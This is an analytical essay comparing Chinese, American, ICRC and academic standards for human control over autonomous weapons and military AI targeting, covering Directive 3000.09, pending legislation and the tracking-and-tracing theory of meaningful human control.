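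In its 2022 paper, China argues that a general prohibition on autonomy in weapons could weaken a country's legitimate defence, or deprive it of peaceful uses of the same technology, for no humanitarian gain. It divides the kill chain into observation, orientation, decision and action, and notes that autonomy at some of these stages need not cause indiscriminate effects. China also considers the subject too immature for broad rules. It wants states to agree first on how remote-controlled, automatic and autonomous weapons differ, and to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons used against equipment from those used against people. It also invites more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, the two characteristics that technology is changing fastest.

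This is a persuasive case against banning autonomy in general. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles faster than its crew can react threatens few civilians, and it would be foolish to treat it like a machine that hunts people. But China's argument includes no reason to require all five characteristics before banning a weapon. States could use China's own distinctions to prohibit weapons that attack people and cannot be stopped, while still allowing missile defence.

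The call for better definitions could also delay a binding instrument. According to Mako's Lieber Institute article, China said in 2024 that it would back one "when conditions are ripe", meaning after consensus on definitions and scope, and it repeated this position in October 2025. The CCW decides by consensus, so any member, including China, can block agreement on definitions and scope.

### The official position since 2025

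China's newer statements are less specific. The People's Republic of China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW that November, doesn't include the five characteristics or any wording on human control of weapons. In it, China calls for military AI that is "people centered", complies with humanitarian law and keeps collateral casualties to a minimum. China also describes the CCW as the most appropriate forum for discussing autonomous weapons and again wants humanitarian concerns balanced against legitimate military security needs. The omission probably doesn't mean that China has withdrawn its earlier proposal, because the paper covers the whole convention and gives landmines as much space.

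An arms-control white paper from the same month is more informative. In the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the government says people must take "ultimate responsibility" and all relevant weapon systems must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". It also says people, not weapons, should decide the outcome of a war, an old theme of Mao Zedong's.

The phrase about unauthorised actions suggests that the white paper wants people in control to ensure obedience, which is not the purpose campaigners have in mind. An action is unauthorised when nobody with the right to approve it has done so, whether or not it harms civilians. Even a lawful strike on an enemy warship would be unauthorised if the leadership had not permitted it. An unlawful strike ordered by the leadership would count as authorised, but China isn't excusing such orders, because the white paper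 separately requires military AI to comply with humanitarian law.

China's votes match its papers. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution urging states to complete the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons. The vote was 156 in favour, with the United States and Russia voting against. China abstained, which avoided any commitment and left others to oppose the resolution. In October 2026 the committee voted on a call for negotiations, with 163 states in favour, five against and nine abstaining. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, names the five opponents, which do not include China, but does not say how China voted.

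China also did not block the treaty negotiations that the CCW's Review Conference failed to launch that November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, attributes the failure to those two countries. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which retells a report in the Guardian, places China among states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. This is weak evidence that China's position has changed, because the same group includes European and NATO states, and the article also names Britain, France and Germany among the countries that resisted a binding law. American officials also said that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that week.

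In March 2026, a reporter asked China's defence ministry about the American military's use of AI against Venezuela and Iran and its reported demand that technology companies allow unrestricted use. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports the answer of the ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin. He objected to giving algorithms the power to decide life and death, and also to letting AI "excessively affect war decisions". The second objection extends beyond weapons to planning software and advice to leaders, which the 2022 paper does not cover. It still allows AI some influence on decisions about war, and Jiang did not say how much would be excessive. He was criticising a rival, so his answer is better evidence of the standard China wants to hold the United States to than of the PLA's own practice.

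"Human primacy" loosely translates *you ren zhudao*, roughly "led by people", which is about who is in charge. The Chinese phrase appears in Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* ("People should direct military uses of AI and prevent a loss of control"). The Chinese answer printed there does not include the English version's statement that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. Jiang may have meant the general phrase to cover weapons, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on the English wording alone.

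The phrase "meaningful human control", which Mako claims China has clearly and consistently favoured, does not appear in either CCW paper, the white paper's section on military AI or the published versions of Jiang's answer. Where Mako quotes Chinese statements directly, the wording is "always under human control". A delegate may have used "meaningful human control" in a speech, but Mako doesn't cite one. In a text from Fudan University, a speaker named Shen set out China's position and likewise called for weapon systems to remain under human control at all times.

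Some Chinese experts do use the phrase "meaningful human control". In another text from Fudan University, a commentator named Sun urges states to seek a minimum consensus on such control over the most dangerous lethal uses of AI. But the government has not adopted his wording in the official texts. The difference matters in practice because an operator supervising fifty drones might be able to suspend any of them at any time, as China asks, without understanding what most of them were about to attack. Advocates of meaningful human control would not consider that sufficient.

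### The debate at home

Chinese officers and scholars discuss these questions at greater length than the diplomats do, though the PLA has published no official policy on the ethics of military AI. Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, explains that PLA writers tend to be indirect because recommending policy is the Party's prerogative. A researcher worried about accountability, for example, will summarise Western scholarship on it and leave readers to draw the conclusion. When scientists at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology wrote about the ethics of lethal autonomous weapons in 2021, they cited only works from outside China. They concluded that the best weapon system at present combines humans and machines, keeping the safety and stability of human judgment and the speed of automation.

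In 2021 the *PLA Daily* published opposing views on whether machines would take the leading role in future wars. Liang expected unmanned systems to conduct nearly all combat, with very few human casualties. Hong replied that people must keep the "right to fire", and cited civilian deaths from American drone strikes. Metcalf reasonably takes the exchange as a sign that the PLA had not settled the question. Since then the newspaper has said increasingly often that commanders keep final authority over AI (Lim, 2026, *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*).

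In 2019, specialists at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research institute, published a list of risks from AI. It included familiar problems, such as the difficulty of assigning responsibility when an AI weapon destroys a civilian target by mistake. It also warned of a superintelligence that could evolve by itself and might come to control or even enslave humanity. This concern makes the inclusion of "evolution" among China's five characteristics seem less strange, though it may also have been a convenient way to narrow a ban.

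Metcalf thinks the PLA's overriding problem is how to benefit from autonomy while giving the Party the absolute control it demands. The operator of an autonomous weapon has to hand control to the machine at some point, and Metcalf says current PLA doctrine does not accept this. This is more his interpretation of the PLA than something its writers say. None of his sources mentioned the Party when discussing the ethics of military AI, perhaps because they took its role for granted.

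Kania came to a similar view by looking at the PLA's command culture. She described it as so centralised that the PLA hesitates to give people much autonomy, let alone machines, and for that reason thought the PLA unlikely to deploy fully autonomous weapons. A civilian example shows the kind of machine behaviour that makes the Party nervous. A Chinese chatbot went offline after it answered "No" when a user asked whether it loved the Communist Party.

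The desire for control can also encourage the use of AI. According to Mayer, the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* treats "intelligentized" warfare as inseparable from the Party's leadership and presents AI as a way to speed up centralised decisions rather than a reason to delegate them. He suggests that senior leaders could use AI to monitor operations in detail. Mayer tends to overstate what the textbook says, but the point is plausible on its own. A leadership that distrusts its officers has good reason to avoid autonomous weapons and to buy software that lets it monitor and direct more of what they do.

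*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of more than 100 articles from 16 Chinese journals and newspapers, found that the PLA intends to strengthen its kill chains by integrating AI across their components, combining information from different domains, getting multiple AI agents to work together and improving data transmission. It also found that many PLA decision-makers were starting to see that this integration might create weaknesses an enemy could exploit. In its 2022 paper, China said that autonomy raises no humanitarian concern when it stays outside the kill chain, as in a reconnaissance drone. Much of the AI the PLA wants would be inside the kill chain, where human control matters most by China's own account.

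Scholars disagree about why China's position is so ambiguous. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) surveyed official, military and academic writing and identified three principles. Chinese writers prefer ethical frameworks based on sovereignty over universal ones. They want the Party to lead human control. They also use ambiguity strategically, to combine international cooperation with national security.

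The 2022 paper reflects the preference for sovereignty fairly well. China wants each country to choose its own regulatory measures and to observe "national or regional ethical norms", although it also appeals to "common values of humanity", including democracy and freedom. The paper never mentions the Party. A foreign diplomat and a PLA officer could both sign the same sentence about "human control", but the diplomat may picture an operator at a console, while the officer would probably think of the chain of command that ends with Xi Jinping.

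Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, argue instead that the ambiguity need not have been deliberate. The economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy each have their own practices, which produce different ideas of how much autonomy is normal, and these pull China's position in different directions. The two announcements of April 2018 fit either explanation, since the government could have planned both or let them coincide through poor coordination.

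The disagreement matters to anyone negotiating with China. If the ambiguity is strategic, China will resist demands for precise definitions, because they would limit the freedom it wants to keep. If it comes from competing practices, foreign governments might make progress by strengthening the Chinese diplomats and scientists who already favour limits. The first explanation seems to fit the five characteristics better, because their wording has barely changed since 2018, while the technology and the wider debate have changed a great deal.

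### Where war control comes in

China's official statements on military AI do not invoke the doctrine of war control, though some touch on its concerns. In paragraph 3 of the 2022 paper, China lists "preventing escalation of unintended conflicts" among the things military AI should help to do. The paper does not explain how, and the rest of it is about weapons. Jiang's objection to AI that excessively affects war decisions is closer to the doctrine, because war control reserves for the leadership the decisions to fight, widen or end a war. But he presented his objection as a matter of ethics, accountability and runaway technology.

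The PLA authors Wu and Qiao raised a related worry in a 2020 *PLA Daily* article that Metcalf translates. They argued that intelligent weapons lower the threshold for starting wars by making them shorter and more efficient. This could lead to frequent violent conflicts and a public numb to them, and the side without such weapons might resort to terrorism. Hong, another PLA author, repeated the point about the threshold a year later. These dangers concern war as a whole, but Wu, Qiao and Hong treat them as ethical problems in the passages Metcalf quotes.

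A commentary on the website China-US Focus comes closest to explicitly connecting the doctrine to AI. It warns that fighting at machine speed could outpace the officers in charge, or "seduce" them, so that a single incident grew into a clash that neither side could easily contain. This is a fear of losing control of a war because of AI, but the passage does not name the doctrine, and the commentary is not an official Chinese statement.

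Any closer link between China's standard for weapons and its doctrine of war control is an inference. The best argument for one is that the standard keeps a single attack under human control, as war control is meant to do for a whole war. China insists that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. Leaders who have agreed to a ceasefire need that ability, because a drone that nobody can recall might sink a ship an hour after the fighting was supposed to end. Planners who want to calculate a war in advance would be equally averse to weapons that evolve beyond human expectations.

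But every military wants to be able to stop its own weapons, so the resemblance proves little about where the standard came from. China's proposal also counts against an origin in war control. Drafters concerned mainly with war control would have had reason to ban unstoppable weapons outright, but under paragraph 12 a weapon that nobody can recall is not banned as long as it can distinguish between targets.

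## The American rule of appropriate human judgment

China's published position on autonomous weapons is mostly a proposal to other states. The United States also has written rules for its own forces, chiefly Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, signed the original on 21 November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved a new version on 25 January 2023.

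The 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive are similar. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reported that the core was unchanged, and that the Pentagon revised the text because of changes in technology, its own structure and the security environment. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the new version, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Some of the edits still matter. The 2012 version required a weapon to finish its engagements within the time its commander and operator intended, and the 2023 version also requires it to stay within the area they intended. The newer version also applies five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, including that the military must be able to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways.

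### Who selects the target

The Pentagon classifies these weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. In its 2023 glossary, the Pentagon gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of such a group, and excludes general classes of target, such as a model of tank. A commander who sends a drone to destroy a column of tanks she has seen on video is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon. If she sends it to find and destroy any tank of that model in the valley, she is using an autonomous one.

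A semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and identify possible targets, show them to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, determine when to fire and steer itself to the target. Even a "fire and forget" missile, which finds its target after launch, can qualify if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the only targets in view when its seeker switches on are those the operator chose. The classification thus depends partly on how crews behave and what the military intends, so the missile is still semi-autonomous if it hits a fishing boat that drifts into view.

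Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that a person can watch and stop before the damage becomes unacceptable. The 2012 version called them "human-supervised", and its definition of an autonomous weapon, which FAS quoted at the time, referred to "a human operator". The 2023 version drops "human" from both, but this does not change the meaning because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

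### The central sentence

The main requirement is that designers make autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". This can be met in many ways. The requirement governs design, so a weapon meets it by making judgment possible, although a separate clause requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. Commanders share the judgment with operators, so a general's decision to open an area to drones can count towards it. "The use of force" may also mean a whole mission with many shots.

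The directive sets requirements that a weapon must meet and names the officials who must approve it. It does not require a person to be in the loop, or even on it, and it does not ban autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense reported that Horowitz said in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

The Pentagon would class the radar-hunting drone with no radio link, which fell into the gap in China's proposal, as an autonomous weapon, because "enemy radars" is a class of targets and not a specific group. The drone would need senior approval, which it could get, and its makers would have to show that it kept to the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the engagement or seek further operator input, and without a radio link this drone could only break off. If it used AI, officials would also have to decide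 whether a shutdown timer satisfied the principle about deactivation. China's standard for an acceptable weapon, which the drone fails, is stricter on this point as written, but China's 2022 paper does not make any official responsible for applying it.

The directive is also meant to secure obedience, which brings it closer to Chinese thinking than the phrase "human judgment" suggests. Its stated purpose is to reduce "unintended engagements". These are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. China's white paper raises a similar concern about "unauthorized actions". The Pentagon adds that minimising failures does not mean taking the lowest possible risk by "never engaging targets".

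### Testing and senior review

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through testing, whoever buys it and however they buy it. Engineers check that the hardware and software work as specified. Testers then try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. Those responsible for the weapon must also test that later changes have not weakened its critical safety features. AI software must be quick to reprogram so that the military can correct faults found in the field. Operators need controls they can readily understand, with clear feedback on what the system is doing and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

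Most autonomous weapons need senior review as well. It takes place twice, and three officials must approve the weapon each time.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
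| On human judgment | The design includes what commanders and operators need to exercise it | Equipment, doctrine and training have been shown to allow it |
| On testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions |
| On law | Preliminary legal review complete | Full legal review complete |

In 2012 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs sat on the panel himself, and one under secretary was responsible for both research and acquisition. A working group set up in 2023 now supports the reviewers. It includes lawyers, testers and AI officials.

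An approved weapon must be reviewed again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the original approval. This rule could be demanding for a weapon built on machine learning, since retraining the model changes the algorithm. But somebody has to decide whether a change is substantial, and the text includes no measure for this.

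Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, as are supervised weapons used for certain kinds of defence and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. If there is an urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defence for a waiver. The 2012 version of the directive did not let the Department of Defense waive the legal review, but the 2023 waiver clause omits that exception. This change matters less than it appears to, because another part of the directive, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the heads of the armed services to ensure that lawyers review each weapon.

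### The case for a flexible word

The best defence of "appropriate" is that no single human role suits every weapon. A ship's crew may have a few seconds to stop an incoming missile. If a sailor had to approve every shot, they would have no time to think, so the approval would delay the shot without adding any judgment. The important decision comes earlier, when the captain considers what else is flying or sailing nearby and switches the guns to automatic. But when a drone searches for gunmen in a town, its targets look much like their neighbours, and the scene changes by the minute. Unless the gunmen are already shooting, there is usually time to wait, so a person ought to look at each target.

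People also exercise judgment at several points in a weapon's life. Engineers choose which signals the radar-hunting drone will recognise. A commander sets the area and hours in her orders and finds out who else is there. At launch, the operator checks that the commander's assumptions still hold. The directive allows for this. Before development, reviewers look for human judgment in the weapon's expected planning and use, and they assess the risk to bystanders from its design and concept of employment together. A tired operator clicking through a list could satisfy a rule that covered only the final step. Under the Pentagon's approach, officials should at least have to ask at what point somebody knows enough to decide well.

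This is a convincing argument against requiring a person in the loop for every weapon, but a less convincing one for leaving "appropriate" undefined. The earlier people exercise their judgment, the more it depends on a forecast. A commander who finds an area clear at noon can't know that an ambulance convoy will enter it at two. The directive's limits on time and area are meant to stop the weapon before the forecast is out of date. But those limits depend on the commander's intentions, so a drone that searches for targets for ten minutes over open sea and one that searches for ten days over a province could both comply.

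### What the critics say

The most common complaint is that nobody has defined "appropriate". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the standard has lacked a clear definition. The Pentagon's defenders can reply that any definition precise enough to settle hard cases would be wrong for some weapons, and that reviewers decide what is appropriate for each weapon. That would be a good answer if outsiders could read the reviewers' decisions, but they cannot. Courts also apply flexible words such as "reasonable", but they publish their reasons, so people can learn what the word requires. The directive also tells officials to write "concrete, testable requirements" for carrying out the AI principles. The first of those principles calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", so someone at the Pentagon should already have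 had to define the idea.

A second gap is that the directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, which act very fast and can spread beyond their targets. One can defend the exclusion because rules about target areas and firing procedures fit software badly, and the law of war already covers cyberattacks. But it means that a program none of the three officials had reviewed could choose for itself which parts of a power network to shut down, and so escalate a conflict.

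Critics also ask whether the senior review has ever had any effect. In 2019 few weapons, if any, were known to have gone through it, and in September 2023 the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The evidence does not settle why so few reviews are known. Perhaps nobody had asked to build a weapon that needed review, since the exemptions cover so much. This would fit with Just Security, which found no report that the United States had fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon. Officials may instead have reviewed weapons in secret, or waived the review. A long process might also have discouraged designers from proposing such weapons, in which case the review would have had an effect without leaving a record.

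*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, records an enacted section headed "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09". The section also adds provisions on legal reviews to an earlier law about approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons. Congress should therefore hear more about waivers than it used to, though the public may not.

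The broadest criticism concerns software that selects targets. Suppose a program searches satellite images and gives an officer a ranked list of a hundred vehicles. The officer approves all of them in a few minutes, and guided missiles destroy them. Because an operator selected the targets, the missiles are semi-autonomous and need no senior review. If the program is not itself a weapon system, the directive doesn't cover it, even though it largely determined what to hit.

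CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat this whole software kill chain as a weapon system, which would require a new definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Just Security proposes updating the existing definitions instead. There are two arguments for leaving the software out. One is that three of the Pentagon's busiest officials can't review every update to a program that thousands of people use, but lower-level reviewers could handle those updates. The other is that a person still chooses each target. This assumes that the officer really chooses, and with a hundred vehicles and a few minutes he probably doesn't. Leaving out this software matters more than the gap for cyber weapons, because the military uses AI far more for recommending targets than for firing on them.

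### The overdue revision

In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 of 5 June 2026, the White House ordered the directive updated by 3 September and reviewed every year after that. No update appears to have been public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest available. The Pentagon may have issued a replacement without publishing it, although it cleared both earlier versions for public release.

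The memorandum hints at what an update might contain. The new version is supposed to make the Pentagon adopt AI carefully and keep it responsive to commanders, but it must also fit a policy of removing needless obstacles to fast deployment. The phrase "human judgment" appears nowhere in the memorandum. The closest requirement is that AI be "controllable", which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to correct it as needed. A person on the loop could meet that definition. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some of the new rules on sensitive matters may stay secret.

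Senator Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum to warn against a hasty revision (Gallego, 2026). He feared that weaker safeguards would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and argued that the United States could lose its bases or its right to fly over an ally's territory after such an incident. An enemy who knew this would have a reason to trick a poorly tested weapon into attacking the wrong people. This argument is good because it gives a commander who cares only about winning a reason to want thorough tests, and critics of autonomous weapons seldom make it. Gallego also asked about targeting recommendations from decision-support systems, which the directive does not cover.

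### The Senate bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the annual defence act would write the standard into law. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would in effect forbid the military to apply lethal force with AI or autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". It contains much of a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and also draws on Mark Kelly's Senate bill, *S. 4682* (2026), whose stated purpose is to set requirements for human judgment when autonomous weapons use force.

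The committee kept the disputed word but said more about what it involves. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require operators to be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. They would need adequate data to monitor the system, which would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. If the final text made supervision compulsory for every weapon, the radar-hunting drone with no link would probably not comply. American law would then be close to China's condition that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time.

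The draft would also write the existing review process into law, so that a secretary of defence could not abolish it by rewriting a directive. It would create a central store of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon is categorical, but it does not extend to choosing nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have covered. The committee's members still largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them and of military AI. They also made the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that the weapons work, though the administration had proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

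LegiScan's record of the bill, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), shows that a motion to move towards debating it failed on 14 July, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still called for strong guardrails in the act, which suggests that its contents were not settled by then.

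### New targeting doctrine and a new command

The military has revised its targeting doctrine, and two accounts of Bloomberg's June report on the change differ. In Amoussou's French account, AI starts some steps itself. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) ("Media: Pentagon allows AI a greater role in future military target selection"), a Chinese-language account from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes this as a possible transition and stresses that people initiate actions under the current rules. The two accounts are consistent if the doctrine prepares for a change that commanders have not yet made. A spokesman for the Joint Chiefs told reporters that the revision came out of years of study and experience.

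Such a change could be extensive without altering how Directive 3000.09 classifies the weapon. A program could notice a suspicious vehicle, send a drone for a closer look and add the vehicle to a target list, all on its own. As long as an operator then selected the vehicle, the weapon that destroyed it would still be semi-autonomous.

The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes together under a four-star officer. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials plan to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth could "delegate available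 authorities as necessary" if legislation did not come. The Arms Control Association describes the Senate bill as requiring such a command, while Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* describes it as only permitting one.

The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. The mission statement Vincent quotes doesn't mention human judgment, but that proves little because the directive already binds every combatant command. The harder problem is that the new command might both test weapons and use them. A Senate staff member told Breaking Defense (2026) that the bill would give it some authority over testing and evaluation, and a limited power to buy equipment. The 2023 directive makes the armed services, the defence agencies and one combatant command, Special Operations Command,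 responsible for designing weapons for human judgment, certifying their operators and submitting the weapons for senior review. If the new command develops its own weapons, the Pentagon will have to add it to that list.

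## Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" started as a complaint about British policy. In March 2013 Lord Astor, a government minister, told Parliament that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without human approval. It added that this would be entirely legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war and satisfied the rules of engagement.

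In *Killer Robots* (2013), the British campaign group Article 36 compared the two statements. It pointed out that somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so a promise of human control rules out very little until the government says how much control is enough. Article 36 wanted a commitment to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and a treaty to make it law.

States began discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014, and campaigners brought the phrase "meaningful human control" to those talks. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to CCW delegates from Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, defined fully autonomous weapons, which both groups opposed, as ones that would select and engage targets without such control.

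### What the standard asks of a person

Article 36 listed three requirements for meaningful human control. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, why each object was suggested as a target, the mission's aims, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that setting. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) explained that control requires more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

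Later versions of meaningful human control add the ability to intervene. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* describes a 2020 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that combined controls on the weapon, where forces use it and how people supervise it. Together, these proposals require a person who understands the weapon and its surroundings, can foresee its effects, can stop it in time and can be held responsible.

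The words "individual attacks" matter as much as "meaningful". Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several objects, but says control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each require a new assessment of the target, context and effects. A drone that destroys three missile launchers parked together could meet this standard. If it finds the launchers hours apart in three different villages, a person has to make a new assessment each time.

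The Pentagon lets human judgment exercised during design and planning count towards its standard, but *Operationalising human control* says that earlier human input "cannot substitute" for control when the weapon is in use.

The requirement for information also applies to software that the Pentagon's directive doesn't cover. An officer who takes a few minutes to approve a computer's list of a hundred vehicles as targets has taken a positive action, but he can't know why the program suggested each one. He would fail Article 36's test even though no autonomous weapon was involved. The treaty talks are about autonomous weapons, so they have not extended the requirement to this kind of software.

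### The Red Cross limits

The ICRC, which has a special role in developing the law of war, has turned the general idea into proposed treaty rules. Its premise is that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. This is because the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a generalised "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle.

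By this definition a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, and the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) draws on a long history of rules for mines. In 1907, for instance, states agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once their users lost control of them.

The ICRC would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon outright. The first is any weapon whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain. The second is any weapon designed or used to target people. It would allow the rest only within limits:

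- **Targets:** only objects that are military by their nature, such as missiles, military radars and warships. A lorry or a bridge that becomes a lawful target because of how the enemy uses it would be off limits.
- **Duration and area:** short and small enough for the user to foresee what the weapon might meet.
- **Scale:** a cap on such things as the number of engagements.
- **Situation:** only places where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
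- **Supervision:** as far as feasible, a person who can watch the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. If that isn't feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

The ICRC (2026) restated these bans and limits in March 2026. The limits on time and area are meant for cases like the ambulance convoy that arrives after the commander has found the area clear. Such changes are more likely when the area is larger or the operation lasts longer.

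The radar-hunting drone with no radio link fares fairly well under these rules because its targets are military by nature, its commander sets the area, and its software never changes. If the army could show that a link was not feasible, a reliable self-destruct mechanism would be enough. China sets a stricter condition, that people be able to suspend an "acceptable" weapon at any time. The ICRC would allow the drone only where there were no civilians, which would rule out attacking a radar at the edge of a town. The American directive has no such rule and does not ban autonomous weapons that target people. China's proposed ban would cover those weapons only if they also had the five characteristics it lists.

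The least settled part of the ICRC's proposal is the ban on unpredictable weapons. The ICRC gives weapons that use machine learning as likely examples, which could include most new weapons that recognise targets from images. A weapon that keeps learning in the field can reasonably be called unpredictable. It is harder to classify a model that engineers have frozen and tested for months. They may know quite accurately how often it goes wrong without being able to explain any particular mistake, and the ICRC wants users to be able to explain what a weapon does as well as predict it. The ban's scope would therefore depend on how good an explanation had to be.

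### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the Delft University of Technology philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, is the most influential attempt to explain what makes control meaningful. It starts from the observation that a person can be in the loop without controlling anything that matters.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrowed a theory of free will from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. It holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with severe agoraphobia may see an excellent reason to go out and help someone in the street, yet be unable to leave the house. His decisions don't respond to the reason, so he isn't to blame in the ordinary way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a weapon and the people around it as one such process and derived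 two conditions it must meet.

The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. To make this precise, they adapted the philosopher Robert Nozick's test for knowledge, which is based on what would have happened if the facts had been different. A system that passes would register children if they were at the target and would not report any if there were none. If such a fact changed what people had reason to do, the system's behaviour would change too.

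A good record doesn't prove that a system is tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It worked well because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, but it would have misclassified a husky in snow as a wolf.

The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who designed or used it and who properly understood it. Drunk drivers may be incapable of controlling a car when they crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink. Similarly, an operator who has no time to intervene may be responsible for accepting a system that would leave her no time. If she checked the system as well as anyone could expect, the responsibility may lie with its designers.

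The radar-hunting drone can pass the tracing test and fail the tracking test. It passes the tracing test because its engineers and commander understand that it attacks any signal on its list, and they can answer for it. Now suppose the enemy puts a field hospital beside one of the radars. The commander would want to spare that radar, but the drone fails the tracking test because it detects only signals and attacks anyway.

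Now suppose the army replaces it with a drone that has a camera and a large machine-learning model. In months of trials, the new drone breaks off its attack whenever tents, ambulances or people with their hands up are in view, and it would have spared the hospital. But its makers bought the model from a supplier and don't know which features it relies on. The commander has had an hour's briefing and thinks the drone works like the old one. As far as trials can show, the new drone passes the tracking test, but it fails the tracing test because nobody understood it well enough to answer for its mistakes.

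The old drone could pass both tests over empty sea, where little matters except whose radar it is. This is a strong argument for limits like the ICRC's, which keep simple machines in simple settings, where there are few relevant considerations they could fail to account for.

This theory doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention writers who think such approval is always necessary, and another who thinks NATO's existing targeting procedures are enough, but they endorse neither view. They also leave open whose reasons the system should track, which could be those of designers, legislators or policymakers and need not be the operator's. They accept that a weapon under meaningful human control could still serve bad goals, because they regard such control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system.

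### Washington, London and the states that want a treaty

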